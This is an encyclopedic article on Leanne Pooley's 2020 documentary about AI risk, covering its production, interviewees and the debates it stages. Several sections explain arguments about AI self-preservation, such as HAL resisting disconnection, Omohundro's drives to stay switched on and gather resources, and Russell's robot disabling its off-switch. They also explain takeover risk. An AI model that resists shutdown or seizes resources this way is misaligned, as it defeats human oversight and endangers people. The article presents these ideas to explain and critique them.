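# We Need to Talk About A.I. (2020), Leanne Pooley's documentary on AI risk

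## How the film was made and how it presents its case

*We Need to Talk About A.I.* is an 86-minute New Zealand documentary about artificial intelligence that went on sale online in April and May 2020. Leanne Pooley wrote and directed it. The narrator is Keir Dullea, who played the astronaut Dave Bowman in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Twenty-two interviewees, half of them researchers in AI, robotics or software, discuss whether machines will become more intelligent than people, whether such machines would be dangerous and who would control them. Pooley built the film around their disagreements.

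Much of the discussion concerns the difference between the AI that existed when Pooley made the film and the AI that might follow. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, and a superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at almost all of them. The production company, GFC Films, describes on its page for the film how one stage might lead to the next: computers will soon be able to design and program themselves, and will then create smarter AI at an exponential pace without human help. Researchers call such a rapid rise an intelligence explosion. The singularity, another term used in the film, is the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and its later development becomes hard to predict. An existential risk is a risk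 of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

### Pooley and the production

Pooley grew up in Winnipeg, Canada, moved to New Zealand in the mid-1980s and spent much of the 1990s making television in Britain. Her work there included two earlier projects about science, the 1994 BBC series *Big Science*, on the moral and philosophical implications of modern science, and a Channel 4 film on genetic research and reproduction. She is better known for films on other subjects. *The Topp Twins: Untouchable Girls* (2009), about a yodelling lesbian comedy duo, took almost NZ$2 million at the New Zealand box office and won the audience award for documentaries at the Toronto film festival. *Beyond the Edge* (2013) retold the first ascent of Everest in 3D, and *25 April* (2015) used animation to recreate the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War. In 2020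 she also released *The Girl on the Bridge*, about the suicide survivor and campaigner Jazz Thornton.

Pooley seems to have left no public account of why she turned to AI. The closest is a general remark from 2006, quoted in NZ On Screen's *Leanne Pooley* profile, that a filmmaker is "a paid curious person"; she was talking about a documentary on rugby and apartheid. According to the NZ On Screen biography, she has also argued that good documentaries have much in common with good fiction films, including characters to identify with and shifts of tone and pace. The AI film shifts tone and pace often but offers little in the way of characters, and no single person's story runs through it. The closest it has to recurring characters are Dullea and BabyX, a computer simulation of a toddler to which Pooley keeps returning.

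The idea for the film may have come from its producer, Matthew Metcalfe, who had also supplied the concept for *25 April*. IMDb's question-and-answer page for *We Need to Talk About A.I.* lists him as the writer, but Pooley's company, Spacific Films, and her NZ On Screen filmography both credit her. Her claim is better supported, although the "writing" in a film made of interviews is mostly narration and structure, and a producer could easily have contributed to both.

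Much of the crew had worked with Pooley before. The editor, Tim Woodhouse, had cut *Untouchable Girls* and *25 April* and co-written the latter. David Long, who had scored *25 April*, shared the music with Sean Donnelly, a New Zealand songwriter who records as SJD. IMDb also credits three cinematographers (Thomas Burstyn, John Cavill and David Paul), three researchers, a graphics team from LipSync Design and a fixer for New York and Boston. The fixer's credit suggests that the crew did a fair share of the interviewing in the United States.

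The New Zealand Film Commission's *Approved Screen Production Rebates* (2024) lists a final grant of NZ$1,044,783 for the film, approved in May 2020 under the New Zealand Screen Production Grant. The grant was 40 per cent of the NZ$2,611,956 that the production had spent on qualifying items in New Zealand. The full budget was probably higher, because that figure excludes non-qualifying spending. The film's qualifying spending was a little over half that of *25 April* (NZ$4,458,369) or *Beyond the Edge* (NZ$4,748,463). It was closer to that of *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (NZ$2,010,560), a documentary that also relies on interviews and archive footage.

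The film probably took several years to make. Its Apple TV page carries the copyright line "2017 GFC (A.I.) Limited", which appears to be a company set up for this one film. The copyright date is weak evidence of when filming began, but if the interviews started in 2017 or soon after, some of the participants' comments were already two or three years old on release. All of them were made well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

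### An online release

Databases give different release dates for the film. The Danish Film Institute records an online release on 6 April 2020, and Pooley's company, Spacific Films, gives 20 April. AllMovie has 22 April, Rotten Tomatoes has 15 May for streaming, and IMDb has 18 May. These dates are consistent if the distributor opened online sales country by country over about six weeks, which is common for films that go straight to digital stores. NZ On Screen, a New Zealand screen archive, dates its entry 2021, but that entry is for the one-minute trailer. It also quotes reviews of the film from 21 May and 18 June 2020, so 2021 cannot be the year of first release. The Danish institute gives a running time of 83 minutes, where most others give 86. An 86-minute film lasts about 83 minutes when played at the 25 frames a second of European television instead of the 24 of cinema, so the difference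 need not mean a shorter cut.

Universal handled at least part of the distribution. Universal Sony Pictures Nordic distributed the film in Denmark, and NBCUniversal sells it through its own digital shop. The Danish institute lists Universal Pictures as the production company, but the Film Commission and Apple TV credit GFC, and Rotten Tomatoes lists both GFC and Westmark Productions.

None of these listings mentions a cinema or festival run, and there probably was none of any size. Spacific Films describes the film simply as released online, while the same page advertises three sold-out Toronto screenings of *Beyond the Edge*, so the company is unlikely to have left out a festival run for this film. The New Zealand listings site Flicks lists only online stores, though such a page mostly reflects what is available now. Cinemas in much of the world closed in March 2020 because of the pandemic,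 which may have ended any plans for a theatrical release.

### Who speaks in the film

IMDb credits Dullea and the following 22 interviewees.

| Background | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| AI, robotics and software | Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley; co-author of the standard AI textbook); Rodney Brooks (emeritus professor of robotics, MIT); Jürgen Schmidhuber (neural networks); Michael Littman (machine learning, Brown University); Oren Etzioni (then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI); Roman Yampolskiy (AI safety, University of Louisville); Steve Omohundro (AI safety; credited as chief scientist of Airbrain); Mark Sagar (creator of BabyX); Grady Booch (software engineering, IBM); Noel Sharkey (robotics, University of Sheffield; credited as "Joel"); Mary Cummings (human–machine systems, then at Duke University) |
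| Philosophy | David Chalmers; Andy Clark; Sam Harris (also a neuroscientist) |
| Physics | Max Tegmark (MIT; also an AI researcher); Marcelo Gleiser (Dartmouth College) |
| Psychology | Michal Kosinski (Stanford University) |
| Law | Karen Yeung (University of Birmingham) |
| Business | Bryan Johnson (founder of Kernel, which develops brain-recording devices); Louis Rosenberg (chief executive of Unanimous AI) |
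| Film and broadcasting | James Cameron (director); David Malone (science broadcaster) |

"Joel Sharkey" is almost certainly a misspelling of Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. Cinema Clock has the same misspelling, and its list matches IMDb's except that it omits Cameron, so the two lists probably share a source and Cinema Clock's does not independently confirm IMDb's. Neither list includes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to start the public debate about AI risk.

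The selection covers a broad range of opinion but is narrower in other ways. Only two of the 22 are women, Cummings and Yeung. None was working for OpenAI or DeepMind, the two companies that had by then made AGI their stated aim, so the people most committed to building it have no spokesman in the film. In its synopsis, the New Zealand Film Commission promises "the world's leading authorities on AI" and names Cameron, a film director; Tegmark, a physicist who had moved into AI research; and Harris, an author with degrees in philosophy and neuroscience. The publicity left out most of the working AI researchers in the film.

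### Separate interviews, cut against each other

Pooley's film presents its experts in separately filmed interviews, edited so that they answer one another. Greg Wheeler, reviewing it for The Review Geek, describes some scientists dismissing a machine takeover as science fiction and others calling that dismissal dangerous. Jeffrey Sanzel, who reviewed the film for the Long Island publisher TBR News Media, noted how quickly it jumps from each opinion to a rival one. Between the interviews are graphics, dozens of news and film clips, and a score that the human–computer interaction specialist Catriona Campbell described as half menacing and half upbeat, in a review that NZ On Screen quotes. Wheeler found that many of the news clips came from Fox News, with some from other broadcasters around the world.

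The order of topics can be pieced together from the two reviews. The film opens with Hollywood's picture of AI in the 1950s, which most of the scientists reject as a distortion. It covers existing uses such as robot surgery, farming and Facebook's software for spotting users at risk of suicide. The interviewees then disagree more about the danger as the film moves through the singularity, robot rights and who would control an AGI. The closing line is a question about what role people want humans to have, and the final shots show Dullea.

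With this method, when one expert appears to rebut another, the director and editor have constructed the reply, and the second speaker may never have heard the first. Nobody has to answer a follow-up question or concede a point. Quick alternation also makes any dispute look evenly balanced, whatever the real division of opinion among researchers. Even if the interviews filled all 86 minutes, the 22 participants would average less than four minutes each, and the narration and clips take up a good part of that time. Viewers therefore hear mainly the experts' positions, with the reasoning behind them cut short.

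### Dullea, HAL and Hollywood

In *2001*, HAL 9000 is the computer that runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports an equipment fault, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong and privately agree to disconnect the computer if it proves unreliable. HAL learns of the plan by reading their lips. It kills one of them during a spacewalk, shuts off the life support of three colleagues in hibernation, and refuses to let the other astronaut, Dave Bowman, back into the ship, saying "I'm sorry, Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that." Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory units one at a time while the computer pleads with him to stop.

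Dullea played the astronaut who survives HAL in Kubrick's *2001*, and Pooley keeps reminding viewers of this by having the narration mention the film repeatedly. IMDb credits only his voice, but he also appears on screen, walking through crowded streets. Sanzel likens him to a visitor from another universe. For viewers who know Kubrick's film, the casting connects an abstract question to a familiar scene before any expert speaks.

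It also steers that audience towards one version of the danger. According to Sanzel, HAL stands in the documentary for the fear of a computer that becomes sentient and stops obeying its makers. Kubrick's film leaves HAL's sentience uncertain. Early in *2001*, Bowman tells a television interviewer that nobody can really say whether HAL has feelings, and when HAL later locks him out, it says the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. On that reading, HAL need not be sentient to resist being disconnected. It cannot do its job once disconnected, so staying switched on becomes an instrumental goal, meaning something an agent seeks because it helps with its final goal. If the danger lies in goals rather than sentience, there is no reason to watch for a conscious machine in particular. This worry about goals is much closer to what Omohundro had been arguing in print since 2008.

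According to Sanzel, the interviewees repeatedly complain that Hollywood has "hijacked" the conversation, so that most people think of AI as a revolt of the machines like the one in *The Terminator*. Yet Pooley uses clips from nearly a hundred years of science fiction, going back to Fritz Lang's silent *Metropolis* (1927), which she sets beside a passage on sex robots. One of her main interviewees is James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*. The film is rated M in New Zealand for "mature themes and violence", presumably because of the borrowed footage.

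Pooley's use of Hollywood clips is defensible, because a film that sets out to correct a popular image has to show it first, and opening with old Hollywood robots lets the scientists say what is wrong with them. Some of the archive material isn't about robots at all. When the interviewees worry that people will use AI for evil, Pooley cuts to a montage of demagogues. The defence is weaker because, reviewers say, the clips continue after the experts have objected to them, and Dullea is still there at the end. A viewer can accept that *The Terminator* is a poor guide to AI and still leave with its images in mind, because the documentary offers few others of what a superintelligence might do.

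The publicity has the same problem. The synopsis on Microsoft's rental page for the film accuses Hollywood of exploiting the threat for decades, then asks whether it could now become real, though it does present the subject as a clash between experts over existential risk and "exponential gain". The Film Commission's blunter synopsis calls superintelligence, should it arrive, the "single biggest threat to humanity that has ever existed", which several people in the film do not believe. Tegmark and Russell, who do take the danger seriously, had already made their case at far greater length than the film allows, in *Life 3.0* (2017) and *Human Compatible* (2019), without relying on imagery such as a red camera eye.

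## The dispute over superintelligence

The case for alarm in Pooley's film runs in four steps:

1. People will build an AGI.
2. That machine, or a later one, will design better machines than people can.
3. The resulting superintelligence may pursue goals that harm people, who will be unable to stop it.
4. Its builders therefore have one chance to make it safe.

Greg Wheeler's review in The Review Geek presents AGI as the next step after today's AI, and the New Zealand Film Commission's publicity calls superintelligence "more and more likely every day". Sanzel reports that the film asks whether a machine can make itself smarter by programming itself, and whether the change would be gradual or exponential. According to Sanzel, interviewees also say that there is only one chance to get it right, and that whoever leads the field must act like a good parent.

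The reasoning behind the third step is harder to find. Wheeler mentions an exchange about whether AI might kill humanity, but neither reviewer reports anyone explaining why a machine would do so. Several participants had explained it at length elsewhere. Omohundro published an early and influential version of the argument in 2008, though he may not repeat it in the film. *Universal Pictures Documentary*, a short post on his website (Omohundro, 2020), calls the film even-handed and links to one clip of him, about the trolley problem, an ethical dilemma over whom to save.

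### Gradual or exponential

In his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris based the first two steps on three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human intelligence is probably nowhere near the highest possible. Brains are made of atoms and have general intelligence, so Harris sees no reason why other arrangements of atoms could not have it too. He argues that the pace of progress doesn't matter, because any continued progress will eventually produce machines smarter than people, which will then start improving themselves.

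That last step depends heavily on how quickly each machine produces the next. Suppose, in an example that does not come from the film, that the first machine takes 12 months to produce its successor and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The steps last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and the total after *n* generations is 24 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months. Ten generations take just under 24 months, and the total stays below 24 months however many follow. If every generation takes 12 months instead, ten of them take ten years and there is no explosion. If each takes longer than the last, progress slows down.

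Progress at a steady pace can still be exponential. If machines double in ability every 12 months, they are about a thousand times as able after ten years, even though no generation arrives faster than the last. The film's choice between "gradual" and "exponential" therefore misses the main question, which is whether the time between generations shrinks. The size of each improvement also matters. If every generation brings half the improvement of the one before, all the later generations together add no more than the first did, even if they arrive within weeks.

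Harris expected short steps because, he said, electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones. By his calculation, a machine no smarter than a team of Stanford or MIT researchers would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if research requires nothing but thinking. Researchers also have to build chips, train models and wait for experiments to finish, so a machine that thinks faster may still spend most of the week waiting.

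Brooks criticized such reasoning more broadly in his 2017 essay on the "seven deadly sins" of predicting AI. One is exponentialism, his term for assuming that a steep curve will continue indefinitely. His example was the iPod, whose memory grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007 and then more or less stopped growing because customers had no use for more. He also wrote that plentiful computing power does not mean that programs able to do AI research are close, and he compared belief in the singularity to a religion. Harris would presumably reply that his argument requires only continued progress, not exponential growth. That would defend his claim that superintelligence will come eventually, but it would not support the idea of an intelligence explosion.

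Another of the seven errors is to confuse performance with competence. A person who can do one difficult thing can usually do many related things, so people who see a machine do it assume the machine can do the related things too. Brooks's warning applied well to the narrow AI of 2017. Russell gave a partial answer two years later on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), although he was addressing people who hope to stay safe by building only narrow systems. He pointed out that Yann LeCun developed convolutional neural networks to read words and figures on cheques. The technique then largely solved object recognition and spread to other problems. A method may therefore turn out to be general even if a system built with it shows little general competence.

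### Why a harmless goal could do harm

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals will still behave harmfully unless their designers take great care. In a talk on the paper, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Like HAL, the robot cannot do its job once somebody switches it off, so its goal justifies almost any action that prevents this. Extra computing power, energy and matter would help it play more or better. It would stop pursuing chess if somebody changed its goal, so it has reason to protect the goal as well. Better algorithms would help it in every later game, so it also has reason to improve itself and to find a way around any barrier to doing so.

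Omohundro expected every sufficiently powerful system, whatever its design, to try to stay switched on, gather resources and guard its goals, because doing so helps achieve almost any final goal, not just winning at chess. He compared the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

The argument needs a further premise, that such a system will act consistently enough to have a goal in this strict sense. Omohundro took this premise from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, spending money without ending up better off. Agents avoid such loops if they act as though they were maximising expected utility, which weights the desirability of each outcome by its probability. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove its own inconsistencies. Omohundro allowed for some exceptions. For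 example, a system could deliberately add a desire for revenge to its goals to deter attackers.

Omohundro's argument describes where a self-improving machine would end up but doesn't address how close any real system is to that point. Engineers do not write a utility function into a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and its behaviour can change with the wording of a request. His conclusions may apply to such a model only loosely, or only once it does long tasks on its own.

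Russell reached a similar conclusion by identifying a fault in how his field defines its aims. Under what he calls the standard model, people specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. His example, in *Human Compatible* and in interviews about the book, is a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has only its objective, whereas a human assistant knows without being told that fetching coffee does not justify killing anyone or emptying the boss's bank account. On Russell's lecture slides, the robot reasons that it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it must disable its off-switch, and it then resorts to a Taser.

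Russell put the point more formally in an online debate with LeCun, part of which *Fetch The Coffee!* reproduces. Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot and everything else 0, and let *p* be the chance that a nearby human switches the robot off first. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected value is 1 − *p*. If it can press a button that disables the human, and pressing it carries no penalty, its expected value is 1, so it presses the button however small *p* is. Russell stressed that this requires neither hatred nor a built-in survival instinct.

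Russell argues that penalising a robot for harming people is not enough to make it safe. The robot will leave the human alone if it loses more than *p* by pressing the button, but designers would have to set penalties to protect everything people care about, and outside a laboratory they will almost never manage a complete list. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell gives social media as a case where the objective has already gone wrong. Companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks, and he argues that the algorithms learned to make users more predictable as well as to suit their tastes.

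Harris illustrated the same worry with ants. People do not hate ants and sometimes avoid stepping on them, but they destroy a colony without hesitation when they want to build on the site. He argued that if machines become far more competent than people, even a slight difference in goals could be fatal, whether or not the machines are conscious.

Booch, an admirer of *2001*, thought all of this was wrong. In his TED talk *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, he described designing an AI for a Mars mission that would be like HAL "but without the homicidal tendencies". He gave three main reasons for confidence. Engineers teach such systems instead of programming them, so a legal assistant that learns from a body of law also picks up the mercy and justice in it. Knowledge alone doesn't give a system the power to act, and HAL was dangerous only because it controlled the whole ship. If all else failed,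 people could "always unplug them".

The last of these is the weakest, since Omohundro and Russell had both argued that a capable machine with a fixed goal would have reason to prevent it. Booch offered as reassurance that a superintelligence would have to compete with humans for resources, which Omohundro considered one of the dangers.

His point about teaching is stronger, and Russell accepts part of it. Russell also wants machines to learn what people value from what people do. He adds that a machine should start out uncertain about those values and remain open to correction, because uncertainty changes how it treats its off-switch. Suppose a robot is considering an action with a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits and lets the owner switch it off whenever the action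 would be harmful, the average rises to 6, so a robot whose goal is to benefit its owner does better by leaving the switch alone.

The gain disappears if the robot is already certain, and it shrinks if the owner often decides wrongly. Russell also lists problems he has not solved, such as how a machine should weigh the interests of different people, and how to stop it from making people easier to satisfy by changing what they want. Booch said he would trust a well-taught machine at least as much as a well-trained human, while Russell would prefer a machine that still asks permission.

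### How far away, and how much warning

Etzioni's objection was mainly about timing. In March 2016, a survey on his behalf asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable future and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

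Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, pointed out in their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that this conclusion does not follow from the answers. The survey had not asked about threats. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell also noted that three-quarters of the respondents expected superintelligence eventually, and that nobody dismisses climate change because its worst effects are decades away. Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom but maintained that AI risk should be judged on data.

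The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. Etzioni told Inverse that dangerous AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years. Harris answered that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, so a distant date is not reassuring by itself. He borrowed an analogy from Russell, in which aliens send word that they will land in 50 years and people do nothing to prepare.

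The survey's first window, of ten years, ended in March 2026. The respondents were right that superintelligence would not arrive in that time, at least in any form that a laboratory has made public. Only six of the 80 expected it in the next window, from 2026 to 2041.

Brooks disputed the idea that people will have only one chance to get superintelligence right. In the 2017 essay he complained that Hollywood plots drop one new machine into an otherwise unchanged world. He expected people to meet many weaker, merely irritating machines before any dangerous one, and to adjust the machines and their surroundings in the meantime. If he is right, the builders of superintelligence will have had years of practice with weaker machines.

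His opponents think the practice could end abruptly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, published *The AI Doc* (2026), a set of answers to questions about a later documentary. MIRI argues that AI will first make engineers more productive and may then replace them. It says the threshold may be so hard to predict that people are using ChatGPT as normal one day and face a superintelligence the next. This overnight jump is an extreme case, which MIRI says only might happen, but a slower explosion could also give little useful warning. In the halving example, observers would see one new generation in the first year and all the rest in the second.

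### The argument in late 2026

In March 2026 MIRI still described AI that improves itself without any human involvement as a future development. Until then, there is a limit to how much partial help from AI can shorten the steps. If AI instantly finished a quarter of the research but gave no help with the rest, the whole job would still take three-quarters as long. To halve the time, as in the example above, AI would have to remove half the work. The calculation is crude, because AI can also speed up work that people lead.

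Brooks has remained sceptical. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that the world was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists with AI programs. He checks his own forecasts every January. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) included a section on what had surprised him and what he had missed eight years earlier, along with new predictions about language models. Later that year he retired his original tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, partly because many things had gone in directions nobody had expected.

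The third step, harmful goals, is hard to test on existing machines. Russell said in 2019 that giving machines fixed objectives works while the machines are stupid, because people can reset them and correct a mistake. If he is right, good behaviour from today's models is weak evidence that much more capable ones would behave well.

Most of the film's worried participants have become more outspoken. Russell, Tegmark, Harris, Omohundro and Chalmers all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Russell also signed an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

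Yampolskiy's view is more extreme than any of theirs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites his estimate of a 99 per cent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and contrasts it with LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. Neither figure is a measurement, and most researchers fall between the two. In a 2023 AI Impacts poll of AI researchers, half the respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 per cent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the society whose fellows Etzioni had surveyed, declined to take part in the poll. He told Scientific American that he thought many of the questions assumed the doomers' point of view.

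## Machine minds, moral choices and who controls AI

Besides superintelligence, the interviewees argue about whether machines can have minds and make moral decisions, and about what companies and armed forces will do with them. Pooley's main example of a machine that seems to have a mind is BabyX, a simulated toddler meant to be about 18 months old.

### How BabyX worked

Mark Sagar won two Academy Awards for film effects before creating BabyX at the University of Auckland. RNZ's *BabyX at the centre of groundbreaking research* dates BabyX's launch to 2013. An animator normally decides that a character will smile and then moves its face. Sagar wanted simulated brain activity to produce the smile instead.

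*Creating Connection with Autonomous Facial Animation* (Sagar, Seymour and Henderson, 2016) describes how BabyX works. A webcam and microphone supply sights and sounds, and a keyboard or touchscreen stands in for touch. This input goes to connected neural models, each a simplified version of a brain system such as attention, emotion or motor control. The models send signals to simulated facial muscles, which pull on simulated skin modelled partly from MRI scans. Virtual hormones and neurotransmitters alter how the models respond. Under stress, for example, BabyX cries more easily, and if its user walks away it can become more and more distressed.

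BabyX learned through trial, error and reward. Its motor circuits produced random movements, such as a pucker of the lips. If the person at the screen puckered back, BabyX associated its own muscle signal with the sight of that person's face. Virtual dopamine strengthened the association, and praise released more dopamine. Eventually BabyX would copy the person when they puckered first. BabyX learned the video game Pong in a similar way. The team connected its motor neurons to the bat, which at first hit the ball only by accident. Each hit produced a reward that linked the movement to the ball's path, until BabyX moved the bat to where the ball was going.

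BabyX's abilities were still modest. It could copy expressions, play Pong and say a word when its user held up a picture it had learned to recognise. Sagar and his co-authors described the aim as a "large functioning sketch" of behaviour, and its developers considered the brain model far simpler than a mouse's. Sagar told Computer Graphics World that he hoped BabyX would come to move easily between tasks and understand context, and said that modelling the brain would produce more general intelligence than a "statistical black box".

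So far the black boxes have done much better. Language models learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text, and within a few years they could do far more than BabyX. According to Silverton Consulting's *SIGGRAPH 2024 Keynote*, Sagar still argued at a computer graphics conference that AI needs a body to achieve a real breakthrough.

Sagar and the entrepreneur Greg Cross founded Soul Machines in 2016 to sell lifelike on-screen assistants, and its early customers included a bank, an airline and Mercedes-Benz. Keall reports in *Founders out Greg Cross and Mark Sagar out, new investor in* that the company raised more than US$135 million but faced much cheaper competition after ChatGPT appeared. Several of its assistants eventually used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both founders had left by mid-2024. Hunter (2026) reports in *Soul Machines in receivership* that receivers took over on 5 February,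 and NBR's *Soul Machines owes $19.5m in receivership* (2026) covers the receivers' first report on the company's debts.

BabyX has lasted longer as a research tool. Psychologists can make a simulated baby look away at a chosen moment, which they cannot do with a real one. In 2016 Sagar's team was planning to test BabyX on parents, but researchers did not start recruiting 80 caregivers until 2024, for what the University of Auckland's *Digital infant in world-first psychology research* (2024) presents as the first study of its kind. Bednarski, Henderson and Sagar (2025), in *Modulating Joint Coordinated Engagement between Caregivers and an AI-Driven Simulation*, found that caregivers adjusted their behaviour to BabyX's cues.

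### Whether a machine can be conscious

People readily respond to BabyX as if it had feelings. When Sagar offered to demonstrate its pain response at a conference in 2015, the audience reacted as though he were about to hurt a child, then laughed with relief. Most of them were professionals who knew the baby was a simulation.

Such reactions are weak evidence of feelings. Soul Machines also made adult avatars that could run on simple rules, such as looking worried when the user is angry, and some users feared they had upset the avatars. BabyX's developers argued that the mechanism behind an expression matters as well as the expression. A rule-based avatar's worried face has almost no mechanism behind it, while BabyX has internal states that build up over time, affect what it learns and change how it behaves later. The developers still did not think BabyX deserved moral concern, but thought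 a later version might. Sagar told the 2024 conference that a permanent long-term memory would raise ethical issues, and BabyX's memory remains temporary and limited.

Sanzel reports that the interviewees find consciousness almost impossible to define. Chalmers, one of the philosophers in the film, is best known for explaining the difficulty. Scientists can hope to explain how a brain recognises a flame and pulls the hand away, but it is much harder to explain why being burned feels like anything. Chalmers called this the hard problem of consciousness in the mid-1990s.

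Neither reviewer reports what Chalmers tells Pooley, but he had long argued in print that a machine could be conscious. In one thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. Throughout, the person behaves as before and describes the same experiences. If those experiences were fading, a person whose mind was working normally would be badly wrong about them, which Chalmers found very hard to believe. He concluded that the experiences would probably survive, even after the whole brain had been replaced with silicon.

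The argument applies only to a machine that reproduces the brain's organisation in fine detail. BabyX is much too crude for that, and language models are organised quite differently. In a 2023 essay, Chalmers gave the language models of the time an under 10 per cent chance of being conscious, partly because most lacked senses, a body and a lasting memory. He gave their successors at least a one in five chance within a decade. BabyX had a simulated body and senses but far less intelligence than the 2023 language models. AI agents now often combine language models with vision, memory and the ability to act on their own for hours, which weakens some of his reasons for doubt.

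### The trolley problem

Interviewees discuss how to build ethics into a self-driving car, using the trolley problem as an example. The British philosopher Philippa Foot devised it in 1967. In it, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and the driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Researchers at MIT later built the Moral Machine, a website that replaced the tram with a self-driving car and collected about 40 million choices from the public.

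Sanzel writes that to make such a decision, "the machine would have to be a conscious being." He doesn't say whether this is an interviewee's claim or his own conclusion. Taken literally, it is wrong, because a program can make the decision without feeling anything. Suppose a car's brakes fail. If it goes straight on, it will hit five people, each with a 60 per cent chance of dying, for an expected 3 deaths. If it swerves, it will hit one person with a 90 per cent chance of dying, for an expected 0.9. A car programmed to minimise expected deaths will swerve, while one programmed never to steer into a person who was not already in danger will go straight on.

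A defender of the claim could reply that the designers, not the car, made the moral decision when they chose the rule. In a 2019 University of Oxford talk, John Harris, a philosopher who helped develop early versions of the trolley problem, similarly distinguished vehicles that are really autonomous from those that are autonomous only metaphorically. But even a machine that weighs moral reasons for itself might not need consciousness. The philosopher Peter Railton said in a University of Oxford interview (2022) that, at least in the medium term, machines could become suitably sensitive to moral considerations without consciousness. The case for requiring consciousness is stronger for blame, because it is hard to see what punishing a machine that feels nothing would achieve.

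The trolley problem is also a poor guide to how self-driving cars kill people. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. There was no dilemma, because braking earlier would have endangered nobody. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the car's safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

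### Machine rights and merging with machines

The interviewees also discuss whether machines could have rights and whether owning a conscious one would amount to slavery. The passage on sex robots is about whether a machine can say no. These questions depend on whether the machine is conscious. A machine without experience loses nothing when its owner ignores its protests. But if a machine does have experience, building it never to refuse makes the problem worse, because its refusal might have been the only sign that something was wrong. In 2024 Chalmers co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report urging AI companies to start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness before anyone can be sure.

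People might also merge with machines. According to Sanzel, the film includes the argument that people already keep part of their minds in their phones. Chalmers and Andy Clark, another of Pooley's interviewees, defended a version of this idea in 1998, well before smartphones. They imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Bryan Johnson wanted a closer connection, and in 2016 he founded Kernel with US$100 million of his own money to develop brain implants that would improve memory and intelligence. The company later turned to a helmet that measures brain activity from outside the skull, which can help researchers study the brain but does nothing to help people keep up with AI.

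### Greed, weapons and the race to be first

The interviewees agree most about the risk from the people who control AI. Sanzel writes that all of them fear its misuse. They expect a company such as Google or Microsoft to be driven by greed if it gains control, and the military to use AI for killing. They think it should matter more to develop AI safely than to develop it first, and they hope for regulation but don't really expect it. People could misuse AI even if it had no goals of its own, so Brooks and Yampolskiy can share this fear while disagreeing about almost everything else.

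Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in a 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, why good intentions may not be enough. In their model, each team's score is its capability minus the effort it puts into safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the leader has a capability of 0.9 and its closest rival has 0.7 and ignores safety, the leader can put only 0.2 into safety before it falls behind. The model treats that effort as the probability that the winner's AI is safe, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. The numbers are illustrative, but the model shows how a reckless rival limits how careful the other teams can be without losing. A binding agreement would remove the pressure to cut back on safety.

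The film's two fears, of machines making moral choices and of people misusing them, meet most directly in weapons. *are we ready for artificial intelligence?*, a web listing of clips from the film, includes one on "the trolley problem and weaponised artificial intelligence". The title of another quotes Cameron calling the idea of weaponised AI "terrifying". In a 2012 article, Sharkey argued that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, could not reliably obey the laws of war. Those laws require attackers to spare civilians, but they define a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, which gives programmers little guidance. A weapon may have to decide whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer or somebody trying to surrender, which is harder than a car's task of counting the people in front of it.

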